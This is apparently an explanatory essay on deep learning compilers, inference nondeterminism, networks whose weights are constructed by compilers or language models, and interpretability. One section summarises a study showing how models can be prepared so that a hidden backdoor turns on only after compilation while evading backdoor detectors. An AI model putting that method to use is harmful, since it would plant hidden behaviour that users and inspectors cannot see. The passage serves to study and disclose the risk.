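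Other deep learning compilers work in a similar way. *Forge-UGC* (2026) credits TVM with establishing the usual three stages: capturing the graph, optimizing it and generating code. XLA is the main compiler for TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, according to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025). OpenXLA's *XLA architecture* explains that XLA first applies optimizations that suit any hardware, then ones specific to the target chip. For ordinary processors and GPUs, it uses LLVM to produce machine code. NVIDIA's TensorRT and Microsoft's ONNX Runtime are also widely used.

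These compilers have bugs too. Li and colleagues studied 116 confirmed bugs that made torch.compile produce wrong results without warning. Such bugs accounted for 57 of the 296 problems that PyTorch's developers marked as high priority in a year. One such bug kept the open language model OLMo from learning properly during training. Five existing testing tools together found only about a third of the bugs in the study's benchmark. A new tool, based on what the known bugs had in common, found 23 more.

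### Three faults in Claude's servers

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, blames three infrastructure faults that overlapped in time.

The first was a routing error that began on August 5 and sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version that could take in much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change to how servers shared work made it worse on August 29, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and their follow-up messages were then likely to go to the same server. Engineers began deploying corrected routing rules on September 4.

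The second fault, which began on August 25, was a wrong setting on the TPU servers. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a Thai greeting. Engineers reversed the change on September 2 and added a test for unexpected characters.

The compiler fault was harder to find. To choose a token, the software first finds the most probable candidates. This is slow on TPUs because the probabilities are spread over many chips, so Anthropic used a faster, approximate search that was supposed to miss only very unlikely tokens.

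In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always choose that token. They added a workaround and later found the cause. The model computed its probabilities in bf16, but XLA's default settings let it convert some operations to 32 bits for speed. Operations at different precisions could produce different rankings of the tokens, and the software could drop the most probable one as a result.

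In late August 2025, engineers deployed new code that removed this mismatch, and they took out the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. When XLA compiled the approximate search for TPUs, the search sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before the search and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected some requests to two other models, but gave no percentage.

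Engineers isolated the bug in a short piece of code that gave correct results on an ordinary processor and wrong ones on a TPU. They restored the old code, replaced the approximate search with an exact one, and worked with XLA's developers to fix the compiler. This was ordinary debugging and did not require retraining Claude.

The faults were still hard to notice in Claude's answers. The company's evaluations missed the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

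Inference software can change a model's results even when it works as its developers intended. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared the same models in five inference programs and a reference program from Hugging Face. One model with seven billion weights solved 78.47% of a set of school mathematics problems in the reference program and 61.87% in Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. By default, Ollama penalized tokens that had already appeared, a poor setting for step-by-step calculation. Turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.67 points. The same model's vulnerability to prompts designed to get around its safeguards also varied by 8.9 points between programs.

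### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

At temperature zero, the same prompt should always produce the same text. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines tested this with Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open model. They gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The 1,000 runs produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in every run. The runs first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in the other eight.

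Language models rarely use operations whose results depend on the order in which a GPU's parallel cores finish. Many programmers blame the cores for varying outputs because they may finish in a different order each time and so add numbers in a different order, which affects rounding, as it does in training. But when the researchers multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

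The researchers found that the cause was batch size. A server combines requests from different users into one batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. For speed, kernels divide up long sums differently for different batch sizes. In a small batch, a kernel might split a sum of 1,000 terms among four cores, while in a large batch one core might add them all. The results can differ in the last digits. This rarely matters, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the text continues from a different word. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server, although nothing from their requests leaks into it.

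Batch-invariant kernels fix this by adding the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, a kernel can always split a sum into pieces of 256 terms, so 1,000 terms make three full pieces and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 shorter answers took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

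Later work has reduced this slowdown. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that a single request for repeatable output could slow down the other requests on a server. A server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens a second, but only 415 when one of the 11 had to be repeatable. *LLM-42* instead generates tokens at normal speed, recomputes them in blocks of fixed size, and discards any that do not match. *CoRun* (2026) controls the size of each batch and reports 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant software. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest recent slowdown. It fixes in advance the choices that would otherwise depend on the batch, and took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the normal software. The repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used inference programs, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

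Output can also vary because servers save time by storing their computations for the beginning of a prompt and reusing them when the same text recurs. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes tests that sent requests one at a time, so the batch size never changed. With reuse turned off, repeated runs matched in every token and every probability. With reuse on, a model with 16-bit weights took a different course in 37.4% of multi-step tasks, and a version with 4-bit weights did so in 82.5%. A separate test on mathematics problems found no clear change in overall accuracy, because some answers became right and others wrong.

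Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, checked whether the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang cover such cases. For one model, three of the four configurations they tried passed every comparison. For another, all four failed some comparisons of every type. They then built an inference program, Vosti, with a machine-checked proof that a request's results do not depend on batching or reuse. The proof assumes that Triton's compiler is correct. It also covers only consistency, which a program that always gave the same wrong answer would satisfy.

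### What a deep learning compiler preserves

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, define what it would mean for a compiler to preserve a model. Let M be a model that sorts images into categories and C its compiled version. The strictest definition requires the same scores for every possible input:

for every x: M(x) = C(x).

A weaker definition requires only that the highest-scoring category be the same for every x. Developers cannot test every input, so they check a sample.

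Rounding makes the strict definition almost impossible to meet. In one of the study's examples, a model computes ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1, and the compiler simplifies this to 0.1x + 0.2. The two expressions are mathematically equal, but in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic with x = 1, the original gives 0.30000000000000004. The simplified version gives 0.3 if the compiler calculates 0.3 − 0.1 in advance and stores the result.

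Chen and colleagues compiled three image classifiers with torch.compile, TVM and ONNX Runtime, each for an ordinary processor and a GPU. In all 18 combinations, compilation changed the scores slightly but did not change the chosen category for any of the 100 test images. This result is weaker than CompCert's guarantee, which covers every input to a safe program.

They then showed that an attacker can prepare a model to exploit these small differences. Before compilation, the prepared models classified images normally, the trigger had no effect, and four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual. After compilation, the models put at least 96% of images containing the trigger in the attacker's chosen category, and they classified ordinary images almost exactly as before. The attack worked with the official versions of the compilers, whereas Thompson's backdoor needed an altered one. In one test,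 the backdoor was active with only one of six combinations of compiler and hardware.

The models were mostly small image classifiers, with a few small text models, so the study does not establish that the attack would work on a large chatbot. Its title also overstates what the researchers found in ordinary models. They searched 100 popular image models for inputs on which compilation changed the answer and found some for 31 of them, but they looked specifically for inputs on which the top two categories were nearly tied. This proves that compilation can change a model's answer, but not that anyone had hidden a backdoor in those models.

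### Which version should an inspector test?

An inspector should test the complete system that users will use, with the same weights, compiled software, settings and type of hardware. Testing the weights in a reference program can reveal most of what a model has learned, but it would have missed all three of the Claude faults and the backdoors that appeared only after compilation. When a company runs one model on several types of chip, as Anthropic does, the inspector should test the model on each type.

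To make such a test repeatable, the inspector has to record more than the model's name. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports bit-identical results when the chip type, software versions, number format and division of the model among chips all stayed the same. The batch size and any stored computations also matter, unless the software makes the results independent of them.

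Sometimes an inspector will have only an executable, because compilers for phones and other small devices can pack the weights and the code together. In *NeuroDeX*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) recovered nearly identical models from 88 such executables, which would let an inspector examine the weights. The inspector would still have to test the original executable, since the recovered model may round numbers differently.

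A test also goes out of date when the software changes. In August 2025, Claude's operators made several changes that affected its answers, while the model names that users selected stayed the same. Pape and colleagues recommend that providers attach a fingerprint of the system to each response, so that users can tell when the system has changed. An inspector could use these fingerprints to decide when to repeat the tests, if they cover the compiled software and its settings as well as the weights.

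## Writing a program directly into weights

People can set a network's weights deliberately to carry out a known procedure, instead of training the network. These constructed weights, like those of the two-layer fee network, can come from source code much as machine code does. Researchers have built compilers that produce them, and in 2026 language models began to write them too.

### Compiling "not" into a matrix

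Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *Compiling to linear neurons*, describe Cajal, a small programming language whose programs compile to neurons. Its only basic values are true and false. The compiler represents true as the pair of numbers (1, 0) and false as (0, 1). In everyday programming notation, the function "not" is

```
not x = if x then False else True
```

A conditional compiles to a weighted sum. If the test comes out as (a, b), the result is

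a × (the "then" value) + b × (the "else" value).

For `not`, this is a × (0, 1) + b × (1, 0) = (b, a), so the compiled function swaps the two numbers. Four weights are enough to do it. Programmers write them as a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers, with one row for each neuron:

```
0  1
1  0
```

The upper neuron multiplies a by 0 and b by 1, so it outputs b, and the lower neuron outputs a. Swapping the two values turns true, (1, 0), into false, (0, 1), and false into true. The neurons are linear because they have no bias or activation function.

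A single number would not work in place of the pair. If true were 2 and false were 5, the weight for `not` would have to be 2.5 to turn 2 into 5, but 0.4 to turn 5 into 2.

Velez-Ginorio and colleagues proved that the compiler preserves what programs do. Let e be a complete program whose result is true or false, let v be one of those two values, and let ⟦e⟧ be the pair of numbers that the compiled version of e produces. Then

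if e evaluates to v, then ⟦e⟧ = ⟦v⟧;

if e does not evaluate to v, then ⟦e⟧ ≠ ⟦v⟧.

The second line is needed because a compiler that turned every program into (1, 0) would satisfy the first. The theorem is a form of semantic preservation, like CompCert's, but for weights instead of machine code. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues know of no earlier correctness proof for a compiler of this kind.

The theorem depends on a restriction. Cajal accepts only linear programs, which use each variable exactly once when they run. It rejects this function, for example, because `x` appears in the test and again in a branch:

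```
if x then False else x
```

By the rule for conditionals, the function would compile to a × (0, 1) + b × (a, b) = (ab, a + b²). This correctly returns false whether the input is true or false. But a matrix can only multiply its inputs by fixed weights, not by each other, so no matrix can compute ab. A programmer has to write `if x then False else False` instead.

Cajal can still express rules with two inputs, such as the payment rule that requires approval from both the manager and the accountant. The manager's answer selects one of two matrices, which then acts on the accountant's answer. If the manager approved, the matrix leaves the accountant's answer unchanged; otherwise, it makes the result false.

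The restriction makes the weights easy for the compiler to find. A linear function of (a, b) is determined by its results for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the compiler computes those two results and writes them as the columns of the matrix. This shortcut does not work for networks with activations. *Compiling to Recurrent Neurons* (Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study by the same group, notes that finding the right weights for such networks is typically NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast for all large cases.

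Few useful tasks involve only true and false, so the researchers combined compiled neurons with trained ones. In one experiment, a network received an image of a handwritten digit. It had to return the image unchanged if the digit was a 1 and otherwise turn it into a 1. The Cajal program supplied the conditional, and the network had to learn to recognize a 1 and to draw one. An ordinary network with the same number of trainable weights, 627,200, produced the same picture of a 1 for every input. The network with the compiled conditional learned to return the 1s almost unchanged.

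Knowing the program also helped with debugging. The combined network handled one image of a 1 badly, and the researchers suspected that it had mistaken the digit for a 2. They could check this because they knew which two numbers held the answer to "is it a 1?". When they corrected those numbers by hand, the network returned the right image. They then added a training penalty for this kind of mistake, which fixed the fault.

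The correctness theorem does not fully cover such mixed networks, because a trained part may pass on a value like (1.3, 4.7), which is neither true nor false and makes the compiled conditional blend its two branches. The follow-up study adds whole numbers and repetition to the language, so a program can, for example, blur an image of the digit n exactly n times. In that task, a version with random numbers in place of the compiled weights learned about as well as the correctly compiled one. The benefit for learning may therefore come more from how the parts are connected than from the program itself.

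### A RASP program inside a transformer

Language models use a more complicated design, the transformer, in which each layer adds something to the row of numbers for each position in the text. Attention layers move information between positions, while feed-forward layers work on each position separately. In 2021 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav published RASP, a programming language whose operations match what these layers can do. In 2023 Lindner, Kramár and colleagues published Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

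Their main example calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0. The `select` line selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The last line averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input "xacx", the values are as follows.

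| Token | `is_x` | Positions averaged | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1 and 2 | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | 1 to 3 | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | 1 to 4 | 1/2 |

Tracr gives every variable its own place in the row of numbers. The compiled model has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve describe the input, including which token it is and where it stands, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

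A feed-forward layer computes `is_x`. Tracr sets the layer's weights so that it works as a lookup table. If the number for "this token is x" is 1, the layer writes a 1 in the place for `is_x`. Otherwise, it leaves a 0 there.

An attention layer computes the average. For each position, the layer scores the positions it could read from and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, using the same formula that turns a language model's token scores into probabilities. Tracr chooses weights that give every selected position the same high score and all others a much lower one. At the "c" in "xacx", the three selected positions each get a share of one third. Another set of weights determines what the layer reads, here `is_x`, and where it writes, here `frac_prevs`. The layer therefore writes 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.

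Tracr's stages resemble those of a C compiler. It first turns the program into a graph of operations and works out which values each variable can take. It then translates each operation into a ready-made block of neurons or attention, and assigns the blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on. This produces a description in an intermediate language called Craft, where every number still has a label. Lindner and colleagues compare Craft to assembly code. Finally, Tracr writes out the plain weight matrices.

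People control a model compiled with Tracr through its source code. To compute the fraction of "a" instead of "x", someone changes one letter in the program and recompiles it, which changes the lookup table in the feed-forward layer. Tracr can also compile programs that sort numbers or check whether brackets match. To sort, one part of the model counts how many numbers are smaller than each number, which gives that number's place in the sorted list, and an attention layer then moves the number there.

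Further training can break the link between source and weights. Compiled models are wasteful because every variable has its own place, so Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress them into fewer numbers. The fraction program worked as well with 6 numbers per position as with 14. The sorting program also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its internal values no longer matched the original's. It had apparently begun to store each target position as a single quantity, instead of using a separate place for each possible position as the compiled version did. The RASP program no longer described how the model reached its results, though it still described the results correctly.

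Tracr was meant to help mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to work out which computations happen inside a trained network. Researchers usually can't check such an explanation because nobody knows the right answer, but with a compiled model they do. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes collections of 121 and 86 RASP programs that researchers can use for such checks.

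Compiled weights also make decompilation possible. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated many pairs of RASP programs and compiled weights, then trained a model to recover the program from the weights. The model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its outputs were functionally equivalent to the originals. This is encouraging only for weights that Tracr produced, since the model had learned the patterns of that one compiler.

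Lindner and colleagues warn that "we will likely never compile fully featured language models in Tracr". They treat success on compiled models as a minimum requirement, because a method that explains compiled models correctly may still fail on trained ones.

### Game-playing networks written by a language model

Until recently, people constructed weights by hand or with human-designed compilers. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) lists RASP, Tracr and hand-built layers that store facts among this earlier work. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a general-purpose language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could construct weights from a description in ordinary language.

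The task was to play simplified versions of old Atari games. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball in play and knock out bricks. The network sees a grid of 10 by 10 squares and has six inputs for each square, one for each kind of object, so it has 600 inputs. Two layers of 32 neurons follow, and then six outputs, one for each action. With biases, that makes

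600 × 32 + 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 + 32 × 6 + 6 = 20,486 weights.

Astra received the game's rules and source code and had to write the weights in a single reply. It had no tools, so it could not run code, train the network or watch it play.

For comparison, the MIT group trained networks of the same shape with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that adjusts weights to raise a score over many games. Within days, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI, repeated the experiment. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, they also asked Astra for the same strategies as Python programs. The table gives average scores.

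| Player | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's network, MIT | 517.4 | 53.1 | 53.2 |
| Astra's networks, Turing Institute | 456.9 | 25.5 | 66.2 |
| Astra's Python program | 695.7 | no result | 127.0 |
| PPO, 100 million steps | 15.8 | 5.6 | 25.8 |
| PPO, 500 million steps | 25.3 | 88.9 | 55.2 |

The PPO baseline that Astra beat by a wide margin on Breakout was weak. Goworek and colleagues cite another study in which a well-tuned PPO network averaged 679.3 on the same game. The set-ups may differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but well-trained networks probably beat Astra's written ones. With 500 million training steps, even the weak baseline did better on Seaquest and slightly better than the MIT network on Asterix.

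The MIT group also had Astra write a network of 1.5 million weights for Go on a small board, this time with Python available. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that if Astra could first test its network with 50 runs, the network won 70% to 79% of its games against a trained network of the same size. Without test runs, it won only 26% to 43%.

Astra could in theory have remembered a Breakout network from its training data. To rule this out, Goworek and colleagues invented two versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. Astra's networks for these versions averaged 515, while its network for the normal game scored almost nothing on them, so Astra must have worked from the rules it was given.

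Maier argues that Astra designed an ordinary program and translated it into weights. The Turing Institute's results support him. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, wrote a Python program that scored 580 on Breakout, but the network it wrote scored only 31. Astra, released that September, was the first model in the comparison whose networks kept half to two-thirds of its programs' scores. Models could thus already devise good strategies before Astra, and its new ability was translating them into weights.

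The weights also look like a program. In the MIT network for Breakout, only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero, and only six of the 32 neurons in the first layer do anything. These six compute where the ball will land relative to the paddle, and the second layer moves the paddle there. Many of the weights into the second layer are in the hundreds, so a small change in the ball's expected position switches a neuron fully on or off. In a network trained with PPO, nearly all the weights are nonzero and most are small, with a median size of 0.08.

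### Turning a written network back into Python

If a written network is a translated program, it should be possible to translate it back. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra's Breakout network to two language models, Astra itself and Claude Opus 5.5, which worked separately. Each received the weights, the network's shape, and the game's rules and source code. They could use Python to analyse the weights but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Astra took about four minutes and Opus 5.5 about six.

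Both models produced Python programs that chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Over 1,000 games, the programs and the network had the same average score, 502.9. The two models' explanations of how the network works also matched. In both accounts, two neurons register the ball's direction and another four calculate its landing column, allowing for any bounces off the walls. The position of the bricks has no effect on the network's moves.

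The network never aims at the bricks, and people normally learn this kind of fact from source code. Someone watching it play would see that it hits many bricks, but not that it does so without aiming. A developer who wanted it to aim would know from the Python program that they had to add that strategy.

The programs also reproduced flaws. When the same two models decompiled weaker networks made by other language models, including one that scored 1 point, their programs again matched in every state tested. The matches are strong evidence but not proof, because the researchers did not check every possible state. The researchers relied on instructions to keep the models from running the networks, and another AI agent later confirmed that both had complied. The study also found that trained networks are much harder to read.

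A language model is a less dependable compiler than Tracr or Cajal. Tracr applies fixed rules to a program, whereas three identical requests to Astra produced Breakout networks that scored 514, 550 and 307. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several language models on 42 tasks that involve reading, changing or writing weights. The best models could write working controllers without running them, but they could not tell an impossible change from a difficult one. Cajal's compiler, by contrast, rejects a program outside its rules.

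*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes a physical use of the method, in which a small network written by language models steers a real tractor. Steering is another task with a procedure that people can state. For example, when the tractor drifts from the planned line, it should turn back towards it.

### Why handwritten digits are harder

Goworek and colleagues also asked Astra for a network that recognizes handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels, a task for which nobody has a good set of rules. As with the games, Astra had to answer in one reply without tools, and it saw none of the images.

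| Method | Digits recognized |
|---|---|
| Astra's written networks, average of three | 49.6% |
| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Training on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

Astra did far better than guessing, which would be right about 10% of the time. It designed detectors for strokes, loops and patches of ink, then combined them to match several hand-drawn versions of each digit. Its networks recognized 74% to 86% of the 0s and 1s, but only 17% to 23% of the 9s.

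A few rules about the ball's exact position are enough to play Breakout well. A handwritten 9 is roughly "a loop with a tail", but that description does not determine which of the 784 pixels should be dark. Some people leave the loop open, so that the digit resembles a 4, and others draw the tail straight or curved. Anyone writing the weights has to decide how much each difference should count. People recognize digits without knowing how they weigh these differences, so they cannot write the numbers down or explain them to a language model. Training finds suitable values by testing them on thousands of examples.

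The problem is even greater for a chatbot, because nobody has a list of rules for answering any question a user might ask. MYCIN's rules covered only infections and were still incomplete. If such a list existed for a chatbot, ordinary code could usually carry it out, probably better than constructed weights could. Every language model in the Turing Institute's comparison scored higher with Python programs than with written networks. Constructed weights are therefore most useful as test cases for interpretability, or as parts of a larger network that also learns, as with Cajal.

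The digit test does not establish that only training can produce good weights, because Astra lacked the images as well as a procedure. The method that scored 82.0% had the images but needed no gradient descent. It can even be written as a layer of ten neurons. Let x be the pixels of a new image and m the average image of one digit. The squared distance between them is

|x|² − 2(m · x) + |m|²,

where m · x means multiplying matching pixels and adding up the products. Since |x|² is the same for all ten digits, the closest average is the one with the largest value of m · x − |m|²/2. That is a neuron whose weights are the average image and whose bias is −|m|²/2. A few lines of source code can calculate all 7,850 numbers from the data, and each has a clear meaning, although nobody had to describe a 9.

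*A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, a November 2026 preprint by Kim, applies a similar idea to language. Kim had the language model Gemini 4 Neon design a compiler that fills large tables with statistics from 31.8 billion tokens of text, such as which token tends to follow the last few. The tables make up 97% of the model's stored data. Gradient descent then trains a network of 103 million weights that uses the tables. On unseen text, the combined model reached a perplexity of 46.4, compared with 52.1 for a model with about as many trained weights and no tables. Anyone can recompute the tables from the text, but the trained weights determine how much each table affects the model's predictions.

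## Recovering an algorithm from trained weights

Language models could turn Astra's Breakout network back into Python because the network began as a program. Learned weights do not come from a program, so researchers first have to find out whether the weights contain an algorithm people can understand. Reverse engineers have worked for decades on the related problem of recovering source code from executables.

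### What decompilers recover and lose

Maurice Halstead's work in the 1960s demonstrated that decompilation was feasible. People now use it mainly to study malware and to find security holes in software that comes without source code. Abusabha and Hwang (2026), in *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*, describe how a traditional decompiler reverses the stages of a compiler. It splits the machine code into instructions and translates these into an intermediate form. It then works out which instructions can follow which, traces values through registers and memory, infers types, and rebuilds loops and conditionals. From the twelve bytes of the library's fee function, it might produce

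```c
int FUN_00101000(int param_1) { return (14 < param_1) * 5; }
```

This function charges the right fee for every loan. But the names `days` and `fee` are gone, so the decompiler uses placeholders, and the choice between two fees is still written as a multiplication.

Neural decompilers are trained models that predict the lost names, types and layout. Their output is easier to read, but it may not do what the original did. *Decaf* (Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz, 2026) gives the example of a C function that splits a number into two factors as close together as possible. For 10, it returns 5 and 2. Ghidra, a free traditional decompiler, recovers a correct but awkward version. A neural decompiler called LLM4Decompile produces a much clearer version, but it leaves out the check that the two factors multiply to the right number, so it returns 3 and 3 for 10.

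Decaf, built by Shypula and colleagues, uses a language model to rewrite Ghidra's output in many different ways and compiles every version. A second model then picks the version whose machine code best matches the original. On a set of optimized functions without names, 83.9% of Decaf's choices passed the available tests, compared with 26.0% for the strongest earlier neural decompiler. Passing tests does not prove that a version is correct, but 70.9% of the choices also compiled to exactly the same bytes as the original. Even a correct result can mislead a reader. In the factor example, Decaf named the function `get_shape` and called its results the columns and rows of an image, although the original source contains no reference to images.

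Another way to catch wrong guesses is to prove that the readable version behaves the same as a traditional decompiler's version. *Faultless* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2026) presents a tool that attempts such proofs and usually finishes within a second. Because of Rice's theorem, no tool can settle every case, and Faultless sometimes fails to prove that equivalent functions match.

### Why learned weights are harder to read

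A decompiler reconstructs code that a programmer wrote, but a trained network never had named variables, so there are no lost names to guess. A neuron's position in its layer means nothing, because swapping two neurons along with all their connections leaves the network's function unchanged. The size of a weight is equally uninformative, since doubling a ReLU neuron's bias and incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged.

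The instruction set helps a reader understand machine code. The bytes `0F 9F C0` always mean "set `al` to 1 if greater", as documented in the processor's manual. Comparisons and jumps show where a program branches, and calls show where its functions begin. The instructions of a forward pass are just as well documented, but they are nearly the same whatever the network does. A weight of 0.37 multiplies some number by 0.37, and what that number represents depends on all the earlier weights.

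A single concept may also be spread over many neurons. Suppose a network has to record which of three concepts occur in a text, but has only two numbers to do it with. It can give each concept its own pair of values:

| Concept | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a concept, a later neuron multiplies the two stored numbers by that concept's pair and adds the products. If the text contains only B, the check for B gives 0.25 + 0.76, or about 1. The checks for A and C both give about −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. The network has fitted three concepts into two numbers, but the first number responds to all three of them. If all three concepts occur together, the values cancel to zero and the method fails, so it suits concepts that rarely coincide.

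Researchers call this arrangement superposition, and many think large networks rely on it. It would explain why some neurons respond to unrelated things. In the image classifier Inception v1, for instance, one neuron responds to both cats' faces and fronts of cars.

### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues recovered a complete algorithm from the learned weights of a small network. They trained a transformer with one layer and 512 feed-forward neurons to do addition modulo 113, which is like adding on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock, 60 + 70 = 17, because 130 is one full turn and 17 more. The network reads two numbers, a and b, and gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers.

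There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them. It soon answered those perfectly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is called grokking, and it suggested that the network had stopped relying on memorised answers and learned a general method.

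The method turns numbers into rotations. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. Each step on the clock then moves a point round a circle by the angle w, which is k/113 of a full turn, so 113 steps bring it back to where it started.

1. The input weights turn a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of the point after a steps. They do the same for b.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine the two rotations:

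   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. The output weights give each possible answer c the score

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of 113, so the correct answer scores highest. For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, which the network can store as weights. The products in step 2 are harder to compute, because a weighted sum cannot multiply two inputs together. The network approximates these products with its attention layer and ReLU neurons.

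With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, because 8 × 14 = 112 is just short of a full turn. The network widens this gap by adding up the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores about 1.4.

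Nanda and colleagues found signs of these waves throughout the network. The input weights had significant strength at only six frequencies, and later layers used five of them. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activity. A sum of five cosines, one for each of those five frequencies, explained 95% of the variation in the final scores.

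Such patterns could exist without producing the answers, so the researchers also altered the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss. Removing everything except those frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest had only been adding to the loss. Replacing the activity of the 433 neurons with the formulas did not change accuracy. When the researchers removed the ten patterns of neuron activity that carry the five cosines and five sines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a random guess among 113 answers.

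Knowing the algorithm also let the researchers watch it develop. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized the training questions. Over the next 8,000, it learned the circular method, but its accuracy on new questions stayed low. A training penalty on large weights then removed the memorized answers, and accuracy on new questions jumped. Ordinary tests would not have detected the change in method during those 8,000 passes.

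The recovery took a lot of manual work, even though the network was tiny and the researchers already knew exactly what function it computed. It also depended on choosing the right mathematics. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime had seemed to use a messier method, with activity at every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they appeared this way because researchers had analysed them with waves suited to addition. The networks turn multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms.

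On a clock with 7 hours, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Two numbers can be multiplied by adding their positions in this list. For example, 2 is second and 6 is third, so their product is the fifth entry, 5. This is correct because 2 × 6 is 12, which is one full turn of the clock plus 5. Once researchers analysed the network in terms of such positions, they could describe it with a few frequencies. So when nobody can find a simple algorithm in a network, the reason may be that they have been describing its numbers in the wrong way.

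### Training networks that are easier to read

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) changes how models are trained rather than how they are analysed. The OpenAI team trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

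The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text in Python. For each task, they froze as many parts of the model as they could at their average values without making it much worse at the task. They call the remaining parts a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

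The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. In an early layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the quoted text is about to end, a later attention layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value. The model then predicts the matching mark.

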